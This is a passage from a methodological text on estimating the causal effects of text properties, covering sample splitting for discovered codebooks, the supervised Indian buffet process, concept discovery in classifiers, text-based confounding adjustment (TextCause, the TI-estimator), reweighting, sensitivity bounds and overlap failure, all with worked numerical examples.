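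Egami and colleagues point out that most codebook functions come from the data to some degree. Even researchers who label texts by hand usually read some of them before writing the rules. Problems arise when a researcher uses the same texts to discover a property and to estimate its effect.

### Two problems with using the texts twice

One problem is that the quantity under study changes with the sample. Egami and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary experiment in which text is the outcome. Two of four people, chosen at random, receive a treatment, and then all four write something. Persons 1 and 2 write about candidates' morals if treated and about taxes if not. Persons 3 and 4 write about polarisation if treated and about immigration if not. The researcher creates one category for each subject that comes up.

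If persons 1 and 2 receive the treatment, the only categories are morals and immigration. If persons 3 and 4 receive it, the only categories are taxes and polarisation. Each of the other four draws produces all four categories. So the study estimates an effect on writing about polarisation in five of the six draws, but has no polarisation category when persons 1 and 2 are treated.

Statisticians judge an estimator by how its results would vary if they repeated the experiment. Here each repetition would produce a different codebook and so estimate effects on different things, which means nobody can say whether the estimator is biased. Egami and colleagues call this the fundamental problem of causal inference with latent variables. In a 2018 version of the article, they called it an "analyst-induced SUTVA violation", which describes the mechanism better. One person's treatment can affect how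 the researcher labels another person's writing, because it affects the codebook, even though it does not affect what the other person writes.

The same happens when text is the treatment. Let $g_J$ be the codebook function learned from a set $J$ of complaints and their reply times. Complaint $i$ gets the label $g_J(X_i)$. If $i$ is in $J$, a change in another customer's reply time could change whether complaint $i$ counts as having the property, so the potential outcomes of complaint $i$ are no longer well defined.

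The other problem is overfitting. Suppose an algorithm considers 100 unrelated properties, none of which affects replies, and each estimated effect has a standard error of 2 percentage points. The largest of the 100 estimates will be about 5 points on average, which looks statistically significant. Someone who then reads the complaints will probably find a reason for the apparent effect. Egami and colleagues warn that people easily justify such patterns after the fact, so reading the texts is not enough to guard against overfitting.

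### Discovery on one part, estimation on the other

A researcher could avoid both problems by fixing the codebook before seeing any text, but would then miss anything unexpected in the texts. Egami and colleagues recommend splitting the data instead. Before doing anything else, even cleaning the text, the researcher randomly sets aside some of the texts and responses as a test set. The researcher can use the rest, the training set, to try any number of models, read examples, and name the properties. The researcher then freezes the codebook, applies it to the test set, and estimates the effects once.

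In the example of the 100 useless properties, the winner's estimated effect in the test set would be zero on average. The codebook depends on the training texts but not on the test set, so for estimation the property is as fixed as one named in advance. This is no longer true if a researcher revises the codebook after seeing the test set, so it can help to have a survey firm hold the test data.

The main drawback of splitting the data is lower precision. With half the data in each part, the standard error is about 41 per cent larger than it would be with all the data. Choosing how much data to put in each part is also hard, because the researcher does not yet know how common the property will be. Egami and colleagues used only 10 per cent of their 113,424 consumer complaints for discovery, and found five properties. Complaints about mortgages, credit reports and credit cards were more likely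 to get a prompt response, while long accounts of what happened and detailed documentation made a prompt response less likely.

With a split, researchers may also discover a mistake too late to fix it with the same data. In the second round of their immigration experiment, with 1,299 respondents, Egami and colleagues named the topics of the answers using three categories: prison, deportation and permission to stay. In the test set, they found that some of the names were wrong and that there were further categories. Renaming the topics then would have defeated the purpose of the split, so they ran a third experiment with 1,094 respondents.

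Splitting the data does not remove confounding. If complaints with detailed documentation also tend to concern harder cases, the estimate will be biased in both the training set and the test set.

### The supervised Indian buffet process

To find properties in the complaints, Egami and colleagues used the supervised Indian buffet process, which Fong and Grimmer introduced in *Discovery of Treatments from Text Corpora*. It lets each text have any number of properties, just as a diner at a buffet may take any number of dishes. In an ordinary topic model, by contrast, a text's topics are shares that add up to one, so a biography cannot become more about the army without becoming less about something else. The effect of one topic with the others held fixed therefore makes no sense.

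The model describes how texts and responses arise in three steps:

1. Each property $k$ is either present in text $i$ ($z_{ik}=1$) or absent ($z_{ik}=0$), and its presence does not rule out any other property.
2. Each property has a word profile $A_k$, which makes some words more common and others rarer. The words of a text are the sum of the profiles of its properties, plus noise.
3. Each property adds a fixed amount $\beta_k$ to the reader's response, again with noise.

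In symbols,

$$X_i=\sum_k z_{ik}A_k+\text{noise},\qquad Y_i=\sum_k z_{ik}\beta_k+\text{noise}.$$

The researcher has only the words and the responses, so the algorithm has to estimate $z$, $A$ and $\beta$. It updates each estimate in turn until they stop changing. It is "supervised" because the responses help to determine the properties, so it tends to find properties associated with both particular words and particular responses.

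In the test set, the algorithm uses only a text's words to infer which properties it has. If it also used the responses, it would be more likely to label an ambiguous biography with a high rating as a veteran's, because veterans got high ratings in the training set. Part of the estimated effect of military service would then come from using the ratings to label the biographies.

In their experiment with politicians' biographies, Fong and Grimmer applied this method to 1,246 Wikipedia articles on congressional candidates, with the names removed. They collected 5,303 ratings on a scale from 0 to 100 and used half of them to discover properties. The algorithm found ten, which the researchers interpreted from typical words such as "juris doctor" and "law firm". In the test half, the penalties mentioned earlier were 2.34 points for legal experience and 2.26 for previous political experience. The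 bonuses were 2.43 points for advanced degrees, and 3.21 and 4.00 for two separate military properties. The effects are modest, and the 95 per cent interval for legal experience runs from −4.28 to −0.29.

The algorithm finds different properties from different starting points, and the researchers chose the run whose properties were clearest to them. Splitting the data makes this choice fairly harmless. However, they describe dividing the ratings, not the biographies, and there were about four ratings per biography, so many biographies probably appeared in both halves. If one veteran's biography contains a charming anecdote, readers in both halves will like it, so the test half is not completely independent of the half used to find the properties.

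### Trump's tweets

In their later study of Donald Trump's tweets, Fong and Grimmer kept all the ratings of each tweet in the same part of the data. Between February and October 2017, the polling company YouGov asked Americans to rate the tweets from "Great" to "Terrible". It published an average for each party group on a scale from −200 to 200. Two thirds of the tweets went into the training set, where the supervised Indian buffet process found five properties. The table gives the effects of these properties in the remaining third.

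| Property of the tweet | Democrats | Independents | Republicans | Republicans, adjusted for positive sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on the media or Hillary Clinton | −45.22 | −31.75 | −18.91 | −15.28 |
| Economic achievements, support for a Senate candidate | 10.59 | 10.89 | 16.45 | 15.09 |
| Repeal of Obamacare | −35.93 | −25.69 | −10.27 | −9.41 |
| National anthem protests, other symbolic subjects | 18.14 | 22.66 | 16.89 | 17.37 |
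| Foreign policy, the stock market | 34.11 | 18.84 | 7.84 | 7.39 |

Even Republicans rated the attacks lower than other tweets, contrary to the common belief that talk of "fake news" especially pleased Trump's supporters. But they did not dislike these tweets. Tweets with none of the five properties averaged 98.52 among Republicans, so a tweet with only an attack would score about 80.

The attacks might have received lower ratings only because they were negative in tone. Fong and Grimmer checked this by measuring positive sentiment with a word list. Attack tweets were less often positive, and positive tweets got higher ratings. Adjusting for sentiment reduced the effect of attacks by about a fifth among Republicans and by a quarter, to −33.83, among Democrats. Other differences between the tweets could still explain part of the remaining effect.

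Some of the discovered properties are odd mixtures. One combines North Korea with good news about the stock market, and the estimate of 7.84 does not show which of the two Republicans liked. A researcher who named this property "foreign policy" would have a more interesting finding and a less accurate one. Egami and colleagues describe this as a tension between two of the four things they want from a codebook function, theoretical interest and a label that fits the texts. (The others are that people can interpret it and that it is practical to apply.)

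### The maximally influential feature

Wibisono and Wang search directly for the property with the largest effect, which they call the maximally influential feature. They measure a property's effect by comparing two ways of drawing texts, one that favours high scores $s(x)$ for the property and one that favours low scores. In this search, a neural network learns the score from the texts and outcomes, so nobody has to supply it. The score must stay between two bounds, such as 0.1 and 0.9, so that both ways of drawing give every text some chance of selection.

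The researcher must also say which part of the text may change. A lecturer who wants more students can rewrite a course description but cannot turn a statistics course into a chemistry course. Let $B$ be the part that must stay fixed, which here is the subject. Suppose the four kinds of description in this invented example are equally common.

| Average enrolment | Formal description | Direct description | All |
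|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics | 34 | 46 | 40 |
| Chemistry | 27 | 33 | 30 |

Suppose direct descriptions have a score of 0.9 and formal ones 0.1. For statistics, average enrolment is $0.9\times46+0.1\times34=44.8$ when the draw favours high scores and 35.2 when it favours low scores, a difference of 9.6 students. For chemistry the difference is 4.8, so the average effect across the two subjects is 7.2 students.

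To find the best score, the network maximises

$$E\big[s(X)\,(Y-m(B))\big],$$

where $m(B)$ is the average enrolment for the subject. Direct descriptions do better than their subject's average by 6 and 3 students, and formal ones do worse by the same amounts, so the formula gives $(0.9-0.1)\times(6+3)/4=1.8$. This is the effect of 7.2 multiplied by 0.25, the variance of a yes-or-no label that is equally likely to be either. The weighting keeps a very rare property from winning just because a few texts that have it did unusually well. A score that merely separated statistics from chemistry would get zero, because the differences from the average cancel out within each subject.

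In theory, the best score is as high as possible for texts expected to do better than their subject's average, and as low as possible for the rest. But a very flexible network could memorise which courses happened to do well. If enrolment varied at random around the subject's average, with a standard deviation of 10 students, the true value would be zero, but such a network would reach about 3.2 on the training data, more than the 1.8 in the example.

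Wibisono and Wang evaluate the learned score on held-out texts. Their confidence interval applies to the property the network found and does not show that this property is the most influential. They regard the method mainly as a tool for exploration.

One test used comments from Yahoo Answers, with outcomes generated to depend only on how formal each comment was. On held-out comments, the learned score reached 1.4 on the weighted measure, against 2.0 for a perfect division into formal and informal comments. The best division by topic reached only 0.24, because people write formally and informally about the same topics. The search recovered most of the formality property, but a single strong property built into the outcomes is easier to find than one among many real influences.

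It is also difficult to separate a text's style, which the writer can change, from its content, which must stay fixed. When Wibisono and Wang tried to do this with 20,000 news headlines, the learned "style" was mostly grammatical structure. They also tested two existing representations of style on short reviews, and could tell from them whether a review was about food or drink with 97 and 96 per cent accuracy. A search through such a representation may therefore find a property that the writer cannot change, such as the text's topic.

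### Concepts discovered inside a model

Researchers who explain models also use algorithms to discover concepts. They record a model's internal activity on many texts, look for recurring patterns by clustering or with a sparse autoencoder, and name each pattern based on the texts in which it is strongest. They often measure a pattern's effect by ablation, removing the pattern from the internal activity and seeing how the model's prediction changes.

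When the reader is a classifier, its responses to a given text don't vary by chance, but the sample of texts still does. If the only three reviews that mention Tuesday happen to be scathing, mentioning Tuesday will seem to lower the score. Running the classifier on them again will not help, because it will return the same three scores. The two parts of the split therefore have to contain different texts, as in the tweets study. A different sample of texts can also produce different concepts, so the effect of "concept 7" is not well defined until the researcher fixes the concept's definition.

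*Explaining Language Models' Predictions with High-Impact Concepts* (Zhao, Joty and colleagues, 2023) introduced HI-Concept, a method that searches for concepts with large effects. It trains a small network to rebuild the model's internal activity from ten concepts, and rewards concepts whose removal changes the predictions a lot. Effects measured on the training texts would tend to be too large, for the same reason as in the course example. Zhao and colleagues measured them on separate test texts, 2,500 film reviews and 7,600 news articles.

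For a BERT classifier of news articles, removing a concept found by HI-Concept had an average effect of 0.058 on the test texts, compared with 0.028 for concepts found by clustering and 0.025 for those found by an earlier method, ConceptSHAP. Without the reward for large effects, HI-Concept's average fell to 0.029, so the reward did help find concepts that matter on new texts. However, Zhao and colleagues chose the settings by trying combinations, and they list only a training set and a test set. They may therefore have compared the settings on the test texts, which would make the reported effects somewhat too favourable.

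A newer method, ClassifSAE, also splits the data. In *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*, Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2025) train a sparse autoencoder together with a small classifier that has to reproduce the model's predictions from some of the autoencoder's features. The predictions therefore help determine which concepts the method finds. To judge whether the concepts are coherent, Le Bail and colleagues record where each one is active in a held-out test set.

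They also average the effects of ablation over all texts, which corresponds to the average treatment effect, and over only the texts in which the concept is active, which corresponds to the effect on the treated. If a concept is active in 2 per cent of texts and removing it changes the predictions for those texts by 0.5, the two averages are 0.01 and 0.5. ClassifSAE came second on effects among the five methods compared, but its concepts were more coherent than HI-Concept's, so a search for large effects does not necessarily find the concepts that people understand best.

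Other tools do not separate discovery from scoring. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) presents SAEfarer, a tool for browsing the features of a text classifier. In the paper's example, a sparse autoencoder finds 6,144 features in a news classifier. SAEfarer then ranks the features by the classifier's predictions and errors on the texts in which each is active. The procedure the paper describes does not reserve separate texts for the ranking.

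The autoencoder learns without seeing the predictions, so the risk of chance findings comes mainly from the ranking. Suppose the classifier gets 6 per cent of articles wrong, and 1,000 of the features are each active in ten articles. Even if none of these features is related to the errors, about 19 of them will have an error rate of 30 per cent or more by chance, and these would appear near the top of the list. The rankings also show only which features and predictions occur together. A feature for sports statistics may be active in articles that the model labels as sport without causing the label. Kerrigan and colleagues built the tool for exploration, and a user who finds a suspicious feature can test it by ablating it on new articles.

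Such a test costs much less than in a survey, where setting aside half of the data means losing half of the paid responses. Most of the work is reading some of the new texts and checking whether the concept's name still fits them.

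## Adjusting for the rest of the text

After choosing a property, a researcher can estimate its effect most easily from texts that already exist. The consumer bureau has years of complaints and reply times, so nobody needs to write or edit anything. But polite complaints also differ from rude ones in subject, length and many other respects, and the researcher has to adjust for those differences.

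Real complaints have too many properties to fit in a table like the one for credit cards and mortgages, and nobody knows in advance which of them matter. The full text contains every confounder that the employee can read, but it also reveals the politeness perfectly, so overlap fails when we adjust for all of it.

The solution is to adjust for a summary of the text that keeps whatever else affects the reply but doesn't determine whether the text is polite. Two methods are designed to learn such a summary from the outcomes.

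### One language model with two outputs

The text adjustment in TextCause, the method of Pryzant and colleagues, has three steps.

1. DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, turns each complaint into a vector of 768 numbers.
2. Two output layers, or heads, use the vector, the product and the company to predict the chance of a timely response. One head learns only from complaints labelled polite and the other only from those labelled rude. Both share the language model beneath them.
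3. After training, every complaint goes through both heads, and the estimated effect is the average difference between the two predictions:

$$\hat\psi=\frac1n\sum_i\big[\hat Q_1(X_i)-\hat Q_0(X_i)\big].$$

For example, the heads might predict that a polite mortgage complaint has a 50 per cent chance of a timely response as written and a 30 per cent chance if it were rude. That complaint then contributes a difference of 20 percentage points to the average.

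The separate heads solve a problem that arises when a single network receives both the text and the politeness label. Such a network can infer politeness from the text, so it could make predictions without using the label. Changing the label would then not change the prediction, and the effect would appear to be zero. The language model is also trained to predict masked words, which makes it less likely to discard information about the text.

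Sridhar (2022), one of the method's developers, explains in the tutorial *Causal effects of language aspects* that the design encourages the vector to capture properties other than politeness. Each head is trained on only one kind of complaint, so telling the two kinds apart does little to improve its predictions. But no step removes politeness from the vector.

The method rests on the premise that

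$$E[Y\mid X]=E[Y\mid T,B],$$

where $T$ is the perceived politeness and $B$ is some function of the text that captures everything else the reader responds to. Two equally polite complaints with the same $B$ must get the same response on average, however they are worded.

### Two predicted outcomes in place of the text

Gui and Veitch start from the same premise. They call the method above the outcome-only estimator because it doesn't use a propensity score, and they add one in their own TI-estimator (for "treatment ignorant").

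Their estimand discards the part of the text that depends only on politeness and keeps the rest, the confounding part, fixed. Nobody knows which words belong to which part, so they don't try to separate them. They train a DistilBERT model with two outcome heads, as before, and reduce each complaint to the two predictions:

$$\eta(X)=\big(Q_0(X),\,Q_1(X)\big).$$

It is enough to adjust for two numbers, the expected outcome if the complaint is polite and the expected outcome if it is rude. Suppose a mortgage complaint and a student loan complaint would each have a 50 per cent chance of a timely response if polite and 30 per cent if rude. Pooling them does not bias the estimated effect of politeness, even if people with student loans write more politely, because the subject makes no difference to the chance of a timely response, whether the complaint is polite or rude.

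In theory, the two numbers also preserve overlap. Under the premise, both depend only on the confounding part, so if that part doesn't fully determine the politeness, the two numbers can't either.

The next step is to use the two numbers to estimate the propensity score, which is the share of polite complaints among those with similar predictions. The network has a third head that predicts politeness from the text, but only to keep the network from discarding information about the confounders. The final estimate doesn't use this head's output. All the predictions for a complaint come from models trained on other complaints, so a network can't repeat an outcome it has memorised.

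### Why the outcome model may learn slowly

Double machine learning combines the outcome model with the propensity score so that each corrects the other's errors. For the average effect among polite complaints, the estimate is

$$\hat\tau=\frac1{n_1}\Big[\sum_{\text{polite}}\big(Y_i-\hat Q_0(X_i)\big)-\sum_{\text{rude}}\frac{\hat g_i}{1-\hat g_i}\big(Y_i-\hat Q_0(X_i)\big)\Big],$$

where $n_1$ is the number of polite complaints and $\hat g_i$ is the estimated propensity score. The first sum compares each polite complaint's outcome with the prediction for a rude version. The second checks those predictions against complaints that really were rude, and gives more weight to the kinds of complaint that are usually polite.

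In the invented set of 200 complaints, politeness raised the rate of timely responses from 80 to 90 per cent for credit cards and from 30 to 50 per cent for mortgages. Of the 100 polite complaints, 20 concerned credit cards and 80 mortgages, so the average effect among them is $0.2\times10+0.8\times20=18$ percentage points.

If the outcome model predicts 40 per cent for rude mortgage complaints when the true rate is 30 per cent, the outcome-only estimate falls to $0.2\times10+0.8\times10=10$ points. The second sum corrects this error, because the rate for the 20 rude mortgage complaints is 10 points lower than predicted. Each has a weight of $0.8/0.2=4$, so together they add $20\times4\times10/100=8$ points, and the estimate is again 18.

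If the propensity score for mortgages is also slightly wrong, say 0.75 in place of 0.8, the weight is 3 and the estimate is 16 points. The remaining bias is

$$\frac1p\,E\left[\frac{(Q_0-\hat Q_0)(g-\hat g)}{1-\hat g}\right],$$

where $p$ is the share of polite complaints, provided both estimates depend only on the confounding part. The two errors multiply, so halving both cuts the bias to about a quarter.

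This is why the outcome model's errors are allowed to shrink slowly as the number of texts, $n$, grows. Sampling error shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/2}$, which is 0.01 for 10,000 texts. For valid confidence intervals, the outcome-only estimator needs a model whose errors shrink faster than that, which is hard for a large neural network to achieve. In the TI-estimator, only the product of the two errors has to shrink that fast. An outcome model with errors that shrink a little faster than $n^{-1/4}$, or 0.1 for 10,000 texts, is good enough if the errors in the propensity score shrink at about $n^{-1/4}$ too. Simple methods can achieve this for the propensity score because it depends on only two numbers, but they could not if it depended on all 768.

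### Tests with simulated outcomes

Gui and Veitch tested both estimators on 10,685 Amazon music reviews, using the same treatment and confounder as in the TextCause simulations. They simulated a numerical outcome with a true treatment effect of 1 or 0. The type of product shifted the outcome by 10 units under low confounding and 20 under high confounding, far more than the treatment did. Without adjustment, the bias was about 1.07 under low confounding and 2.14 under high confounding.

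| Noise | Confounding | True effect | Bias, outcome-only | Bias, TI | Coverage, outcome-only | Coverage, TI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 1 | 0.100 | 0.069 | 0% | 57% |
| Low | High | 1 | 0.376 | 0.059 | 0% | 84% |
| Low | Low | 0 | 0.076 | 0.114 | 2% | 57% |
| Low | High | 0 | 0.326 | 0.074 | 0% | 79% |
| High | Low | 1 | 0.563 | 0.088 | 0% | 87% |
| High | High | 1 | 0.548 | 0.049 | 0% | 80% |
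| High | Low | 0 | 0.502 | 0.002 | 0% | 77% |
| High | High | 0 | 0.498 | 0.089 | 0% | 81% |

Coverage is the share of 100 simulated datasets in which the 95 per cent confidence interval contained the true effect. The outcome-only intervals almost never contained it, because they treat the fitted model as exact. The TI-estimator had much higher coverage but never reached 95 per cent, so its intervals are still too narrow or in the wrong place. It also had a larger bias than the outcome-only estimator in one of the eight settings.

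The bias figures probably understate the size of the errors. Gui and Veitch label them absolute, but a few entries in their other tables are negative, which suggests that overestimates and underestimates cancelled out. A bias of 0.002 with 77 per cent coverage is consistent with this.

The method for estimating the propensity score also mattered a great deal. In the setting with low noise, high confounding and a true effect of 1, averaging the nearest neighbours gave a bias of 0.334 and a coverage of 0 per cent, hardly better than using no propensity score, even though the method is accurate enough according to the theory. Logistic regression gave a bias of 0.057 and a coverage of 84 per cent. Someone with real data would not know the true effect, so they could not compare the two methods this way.

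Gui and Veitch attribute the low coverage to errors in the outcome model. When they kept only the 50 datasets with the most accurate outcome predictions, coverage rose to almost 95 per cent in the best cases. They expect stronger language models to help.

### Two analyses of the same kind of complaint

Both teams then applied their methods to the politeness of complaints to the consumer bureau. The table gives the estimated effects in percentage points.

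| Method | Pryzant and colleagues | Gui and Veitch |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 3.01 | −3.8 |
| Adjusted for product and company | 4.03 | |
| The same, with relabelled complaints | 9.64 | |
| Outcome model based on the text | 6.30 | 19.5 |
| The same, with relabelled complaints | 10.30 | |
| TI-estimator | | 20.0 |

In the first analysis, most of the increase comes from relabelling. Adjusting for the text adds 2.3 points to the original estimate, but only 0.7 after relabelling. Relabelling makes sense when a word list misses many polite texts, but it is hard to justify here because Pryzant and colleagues labelled the complaints with a trained politeness score. They kept only the top and bottom quarters, so the complaints they relabelled as polite had scored among the least polite.

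Neither team explains why the unadjusted figures have opposite signs. Gui and Veitch report following the same procedure as the earlier study, which produced a sample of 4,000 complaints, half of them polite. Their figure of −3.8 has a 95 per cent interval from −6.8 to −0.7, about as wide as one would expect from a sample of that size.

The two differences are 6.8 points apart, and chance is unlikely to explain that gap. With 4,000 complaints, each unadjusted difference has a standard error of about 1.6 points. (The 0.3 that Pryzant and colleagues report probably measures variation between repeated runs.) Even if the samples were entirely separate, the gap would be about three times its own standard error. But the 3.01 on its own is barely distinguishable from zero.

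The results more likely differ because the teams used different complaints or labels than because one team accidentally coded late responses as timely. Correcting such an error would make the unadjusted figures agree but give the adjusted ones opposite signs. The teams may have used different releases of the complaints database or of the politeness software, but only their data could show why the results differ.

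The direction of the confounding is also surprising. In an example from Sridhar's tutorial, readers perceive complaints about banks as impolite, and those complaints get slower responses. Such confounding would make politeness look more helpful than it is, and adjustment would lower the estimate. But adjustment raised the estimate in both analyses, so polite complaints must have tended to be of kinds that get slow responses, like the mortgage complaints in the invented example.

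An adjustment from −3.8 to 20.0 points implies very strong confounding. A single property could produce a change that large if, for example, it were 60 percentage points more common in polite complaints and lowered the rate of timely responses by 40 points. But Pryzant and colleagues built their sample by pairing each timely complaint with a late one that used similar words. If Gui and Veitch did the same, timely and late complaints should have been about equally likely to concern any topic with such a large effect on the response. In that case, either the confounder is something that word counts miss, or part of the 20 points comes from error in the outcome model.

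The two outcome-only estimates are both positive and come from nearly the same method, but one averages over all complaints (6.30 points) and the other over only the polite ones (19.5 points). For both to be right about the same sample, making the rude complaints polite would have to lower their chance of a timely response by about 7 points. Gui and Veitch note that a positive effect matches intuition, but this is true of both estimates, so it doesn't help in choosing between them.

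### Reweighting one collection to resemble another

An estimate from one collection of texts may not apply to another, even if the readers are the same. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2023), in *Text-Transport*, start from a collection in which readers received texts at random, and reweight it to resemble the collection they care about. Each text's weight is

$$w(x)=\frac{P^{\text{target}}(x)}{P^{\text{source}}(x)},$$

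so texts that are typical of the target count for more.

The restaurant reviews show what this does. Of the reviews that praised the food, 80 per cent also praised the service, against 20 per cent of the others, and the natural effect of praising the food was 0.44. Suppose that on a second site half the reviews of each kind praise the service. Among reviews that praise the food, those that also praise the service now get a weight of $0.5/0.8=0.625$ and the others $0.5/0.2=2.5$. Their average score becomes

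$$0.8\times0.625\times0.9+0.2\times2.5\times0.4=0.65.$$

The same calculation gives 0.45 for reviews that don't praise the food, so the natural effect on the second site is 0.20. This equals the average treatment effect because praise of the food and praise of the service are unrelated on that site.

The two probabilities are unknown for real texts, so Lin and colleagues estimate the weights in two ways. In the first, they train a classifier to tell the two collections apart. If the collections are equally large and the classifier gives a text an 80 per cent chance of coming from the target collection, the text's weight is $0.8/0.2=4$. In the second, they prompt GPT-3 with a description of each collection and compare the probabilities it assigns to the text.

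They tested both on data where they also knew the responses in the target collection. The table gives the error in the average response, as a fraction of the standard deviation of the target responses. The baseline trains a model on the source and uses it to predict the target responses.

| Source and target | Baseline | Classifier weights | Language model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews: instruments, office supplies | 0.073 | 0.019 | 0.035 |
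| Sentences: mostly positive, mostly negative | 0.903 | 0.832 | 0.378 |
| Comments: Reddit, Gab | 0.351 | 0.257 | 0.943 |

The first row is a best case, since the outcomes were partly simulated and the classifier weights used the true probabilities. The language model's weights were unstable because any particular sentence has a tiny probability, and a small difference between two tiny numbers can produce a huge ratio.

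In the third pair of collections, the results depended on the target. Crowdworkers had judged whether comments from Reddit and Gab, two social media sites, were hate speech. In the Reddit comments, internet slang, words expressing insight and mentions of family had no significant effect on the judgement. After the Reddit comments were reweighted to resemble those from Gab, all three made a comment seem less hateful, and effects estimated directly from the Gab comments were consistent with this.

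Reweighting can't create texts that the source lacks. Lin and colleagues doubt that it would work between technical manuals and Shakespeare's poetry. Reweighting also needs a source in which readers received texts at random, so it doesn't help with the complaints.

### How much the omitted text could matter

Every summary of a text leaves something out. In *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, Lin and the same two colleagues later worked out how far this omission could bias an estimate. They combine an outcome model with propensity weights, much as the TI-estimator does, but let the researcher choose the summary, such as a count of word categories or a language model's vector.

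They measure two things about the summary. The first, $\sigma^2$, is the mean squared error of the outcome model, which is small if the summary predicts the response well. The second, $\nu^2$, is the mean squared weight, which is large if the summary nearly reveals the property. The bias from omitted text then satisfies

$$|\text{bias}|\le\sigma\,\nu\,C_Y\,C_D.$$

The researcher has to supply $C_Y$ and $C_D$. $C_Y^2$ is the share of the remaining variation in responses that the omitted text would explain. $C_D^2$ is the proportion by which the mean squared weight would increase if the summary included the omitted text.

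For the 200 invented complaints, with the subject as the only summary, $\sigma$ is 0.44 and $\nu$ is 2.5, so the bias is at most $1.10\times C_Y C_D$. Dividing the estimated effect of 0.15 by 1.10 gives 0.136, which Lin and colleagues call the robustness value. The lower bound on the effect reaches zero if the omitted text would explain 13.6 per cent of the remaining variation and also raise the mean squared weight by 13.6 per cent. If both figures are smaller, the effect is positive.

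A richer summary usually lowers $\sigma$ and raises $\nu$. If 99 per cent of mortgage complaints and 1 per cent of credit card complaints were polite, $\nu$ would be about 10 and the robustness value only 0.03. In one simulation with Amazon reviews, Lin and colleagues added word categories to the summary one at a time. The robustness value for internet slang stayed about the same up to six categories, then fell sharply when the estimate began to move away from the truth. In most of their other tests, the robustness value rose as they added categories, though in several of these the estimates came closer to the truth only after about the fifth category.

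They also tried real data, using Reddit posts by people taking one of two weight-loss drugs, semaglutide or tirzepatide. They estimated which drug more often led to a loss of over 5 per cent of body weight, and compared the estimates with the result of a clinical trial. Here they used the text mainly to reveal confounders such as a person's health. Almost every summary gave an estimate with the right sign, but every confidence interval included both zero and the trial's result. Compressing two of the language model vectors to 200 numbers moved their estimates from outside the trial's confidence interval to inside it.

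Lin and colleagues judged whether a robustness value is large by removing information from one of the best summaries and measuring how much explanatory power it lost. Neither removing the category for exercise nor masking the drug names and body weights in the posts was enough to bring the lower bound to zero. The bound accounts for omitted text but not for chance, which alone could explain the positive estimate because the intervals are so wide.

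### When the outcome is a model's score

None of these studies was designed to explain a trained classifier, so we can only reason about how well their methods would work for that purpose. Suppose the outcome is $f(X)$, the classifier's score for a review, and the property is praise of the food.

When a review praises the food, the researcher already knows its exact score with the praise, so the head for reviews with praise is unnecessary. The estimate depends entirely on the other head, which predicts what the review would score without the praise but was trained only on reviews that don't praise the food.

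Suppose a classifier gives 0.9 to a review that praises both the food and the service, and would give it 0.6 without the praise of the food. If the network's head for reviews without praise of the food has learned to use only the service, it predicts 0.6, which gives the correct effect of 0.3. If the head has learned to copy the classifier exactly, it predicts 0.9, and the effect appears to be zero. Both versions fit every training review perfectly, so we can't tell from the data which one the network has learned.

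Double machine learning doesn't help, because it corrects the head using its errors on reviews without praise, and in both cases the head makes no errors on them. The guarantee that the errors are multiplied together holds only if the head's predictions depend on the confounding part alone, and a head that copies the classifier also responds to the words of praise. This is another form of the undefined average that Fong and Grimmer objected to. It arises with human readers too, since both heads would fit the average response to each text equally well. Neubrander and colleagues, among others, have since shown that such estimators can fail when the representation encodes the treatment.

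The premise that wording doesn't matter is also doubtful for classifiers. It requires a classifier to give the same score to two otherwise identical reviews, one with "delicious lobster" and the other with "decent lobster", if both phrases count as praise. Two queries are enough to test this. Many classifiers would probably fail, since Ravuru and Srivastava found that BERT responds to most of the superficial patterns they tried.

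Suppose the two versions score 0.95 and 0.85. One can still define the effect of praise as an average over the ways reviewers express it. But the head for praise will predict 0.95 or 0.85 depending on the adjective, and perhaps 0.90 for a review without such an adjective. One can then tell from the predictions which reviews contain praise, so overlap fails for the two-number summary as well. Gui and Veitch point out that a researcher can look for this by checking whether the estimated propensity scores are close to 0 or 1.

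The sensitivity analysis is simpler when the outcome is a classifier's score. Human responses vary partly for reasons unrelated to the text, so the researcher has to guess how much of the remaining variation the omitted wording would explain. A classifier's score depends only on the text, so the omitted wording explains all the remaining variation and $C_Y$ is exactly 1. In the restaurant example, $\nu$ is 2.5 and the average effect is 0.20. If other wording typically moves scores by 0.1, the bias is at most $0.25\times C_D$. The bias then can't reverse the effect's sign unless the omitted wording would raise the mean squared weight by at least 64 per cent.

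Transporting responses to another collection is mostly unnecessary, because the researcher can run the classifier on the target texts. The weights are still useful for balancing a collection so that praise of the food and praise of the service are unrelated in it. If the researcher can get a good version of the review without the praise, scoring it is better than training a second network to predict the score. The outcome model is most useful when the researcher can neither run the classifier on the target texts nor score an edited review, for instance when a company has released a log of its system's past decisions but does not let outsiders query the system.

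## When the representation reveals the property

A richer summary of a text keeps more of the confounders, but it usually also makes the property easier to detect. Neubrander and colleagues illustrate this with two reviews, "I loved this book!" and "I hated this movie!" The treatment is using a positive word instead of a negative one, the outcome is whether the reader buys the product, and the type of product is a confounder. A language model's vector for the first review will encode both that it concerns a book and that it contains "loved". Positive and negative reviews then lie in separate regions of the vector space, so no region contains both kinds to compare.

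This is called treatment encoding. A cruder summary of the text avoids it, but Feldman and colleagues point out that weak representations leave out confounders, which biases the estimate.

### How much overlap can remain

Neubrander and colleagues show how quickly overlap disappears. Let $e$ be the propensity score given the representation, that is, the share of texts with the property among those with the same vector. Someone who has to guess the property from the vector does best by picking the more common answer, and is then wrong with probability $\min(e,1-e)$. The average of this over all texts, $R$, is the lowest error rate that any classifier could reach. For any $a$ between 0 and ½,

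$$P(a\le e\le 1-a)\le\frac{R}{a}.$$

The bound holds because, for every text with a score between $a$ and $1-a$, even the best guess is wrong with probability at least $a$. These texts therefore contribute at least $a$ times their share to the total error, so their share cannot exceed $R/a$.

Suppose the best classifier predicts politeness from the vectors with an error rate of $R=0.02$. Then, with $a=0.1$, at most 20 per cent of the texts have propensity scores between 0.1 and 0.9. For the rest, texts with similar vectors are nearly all polite or nearly all rude. A rude complaint with a propensity score of 0.98 counts 50 times in a weighted average, so a few such complaints can determine the result.

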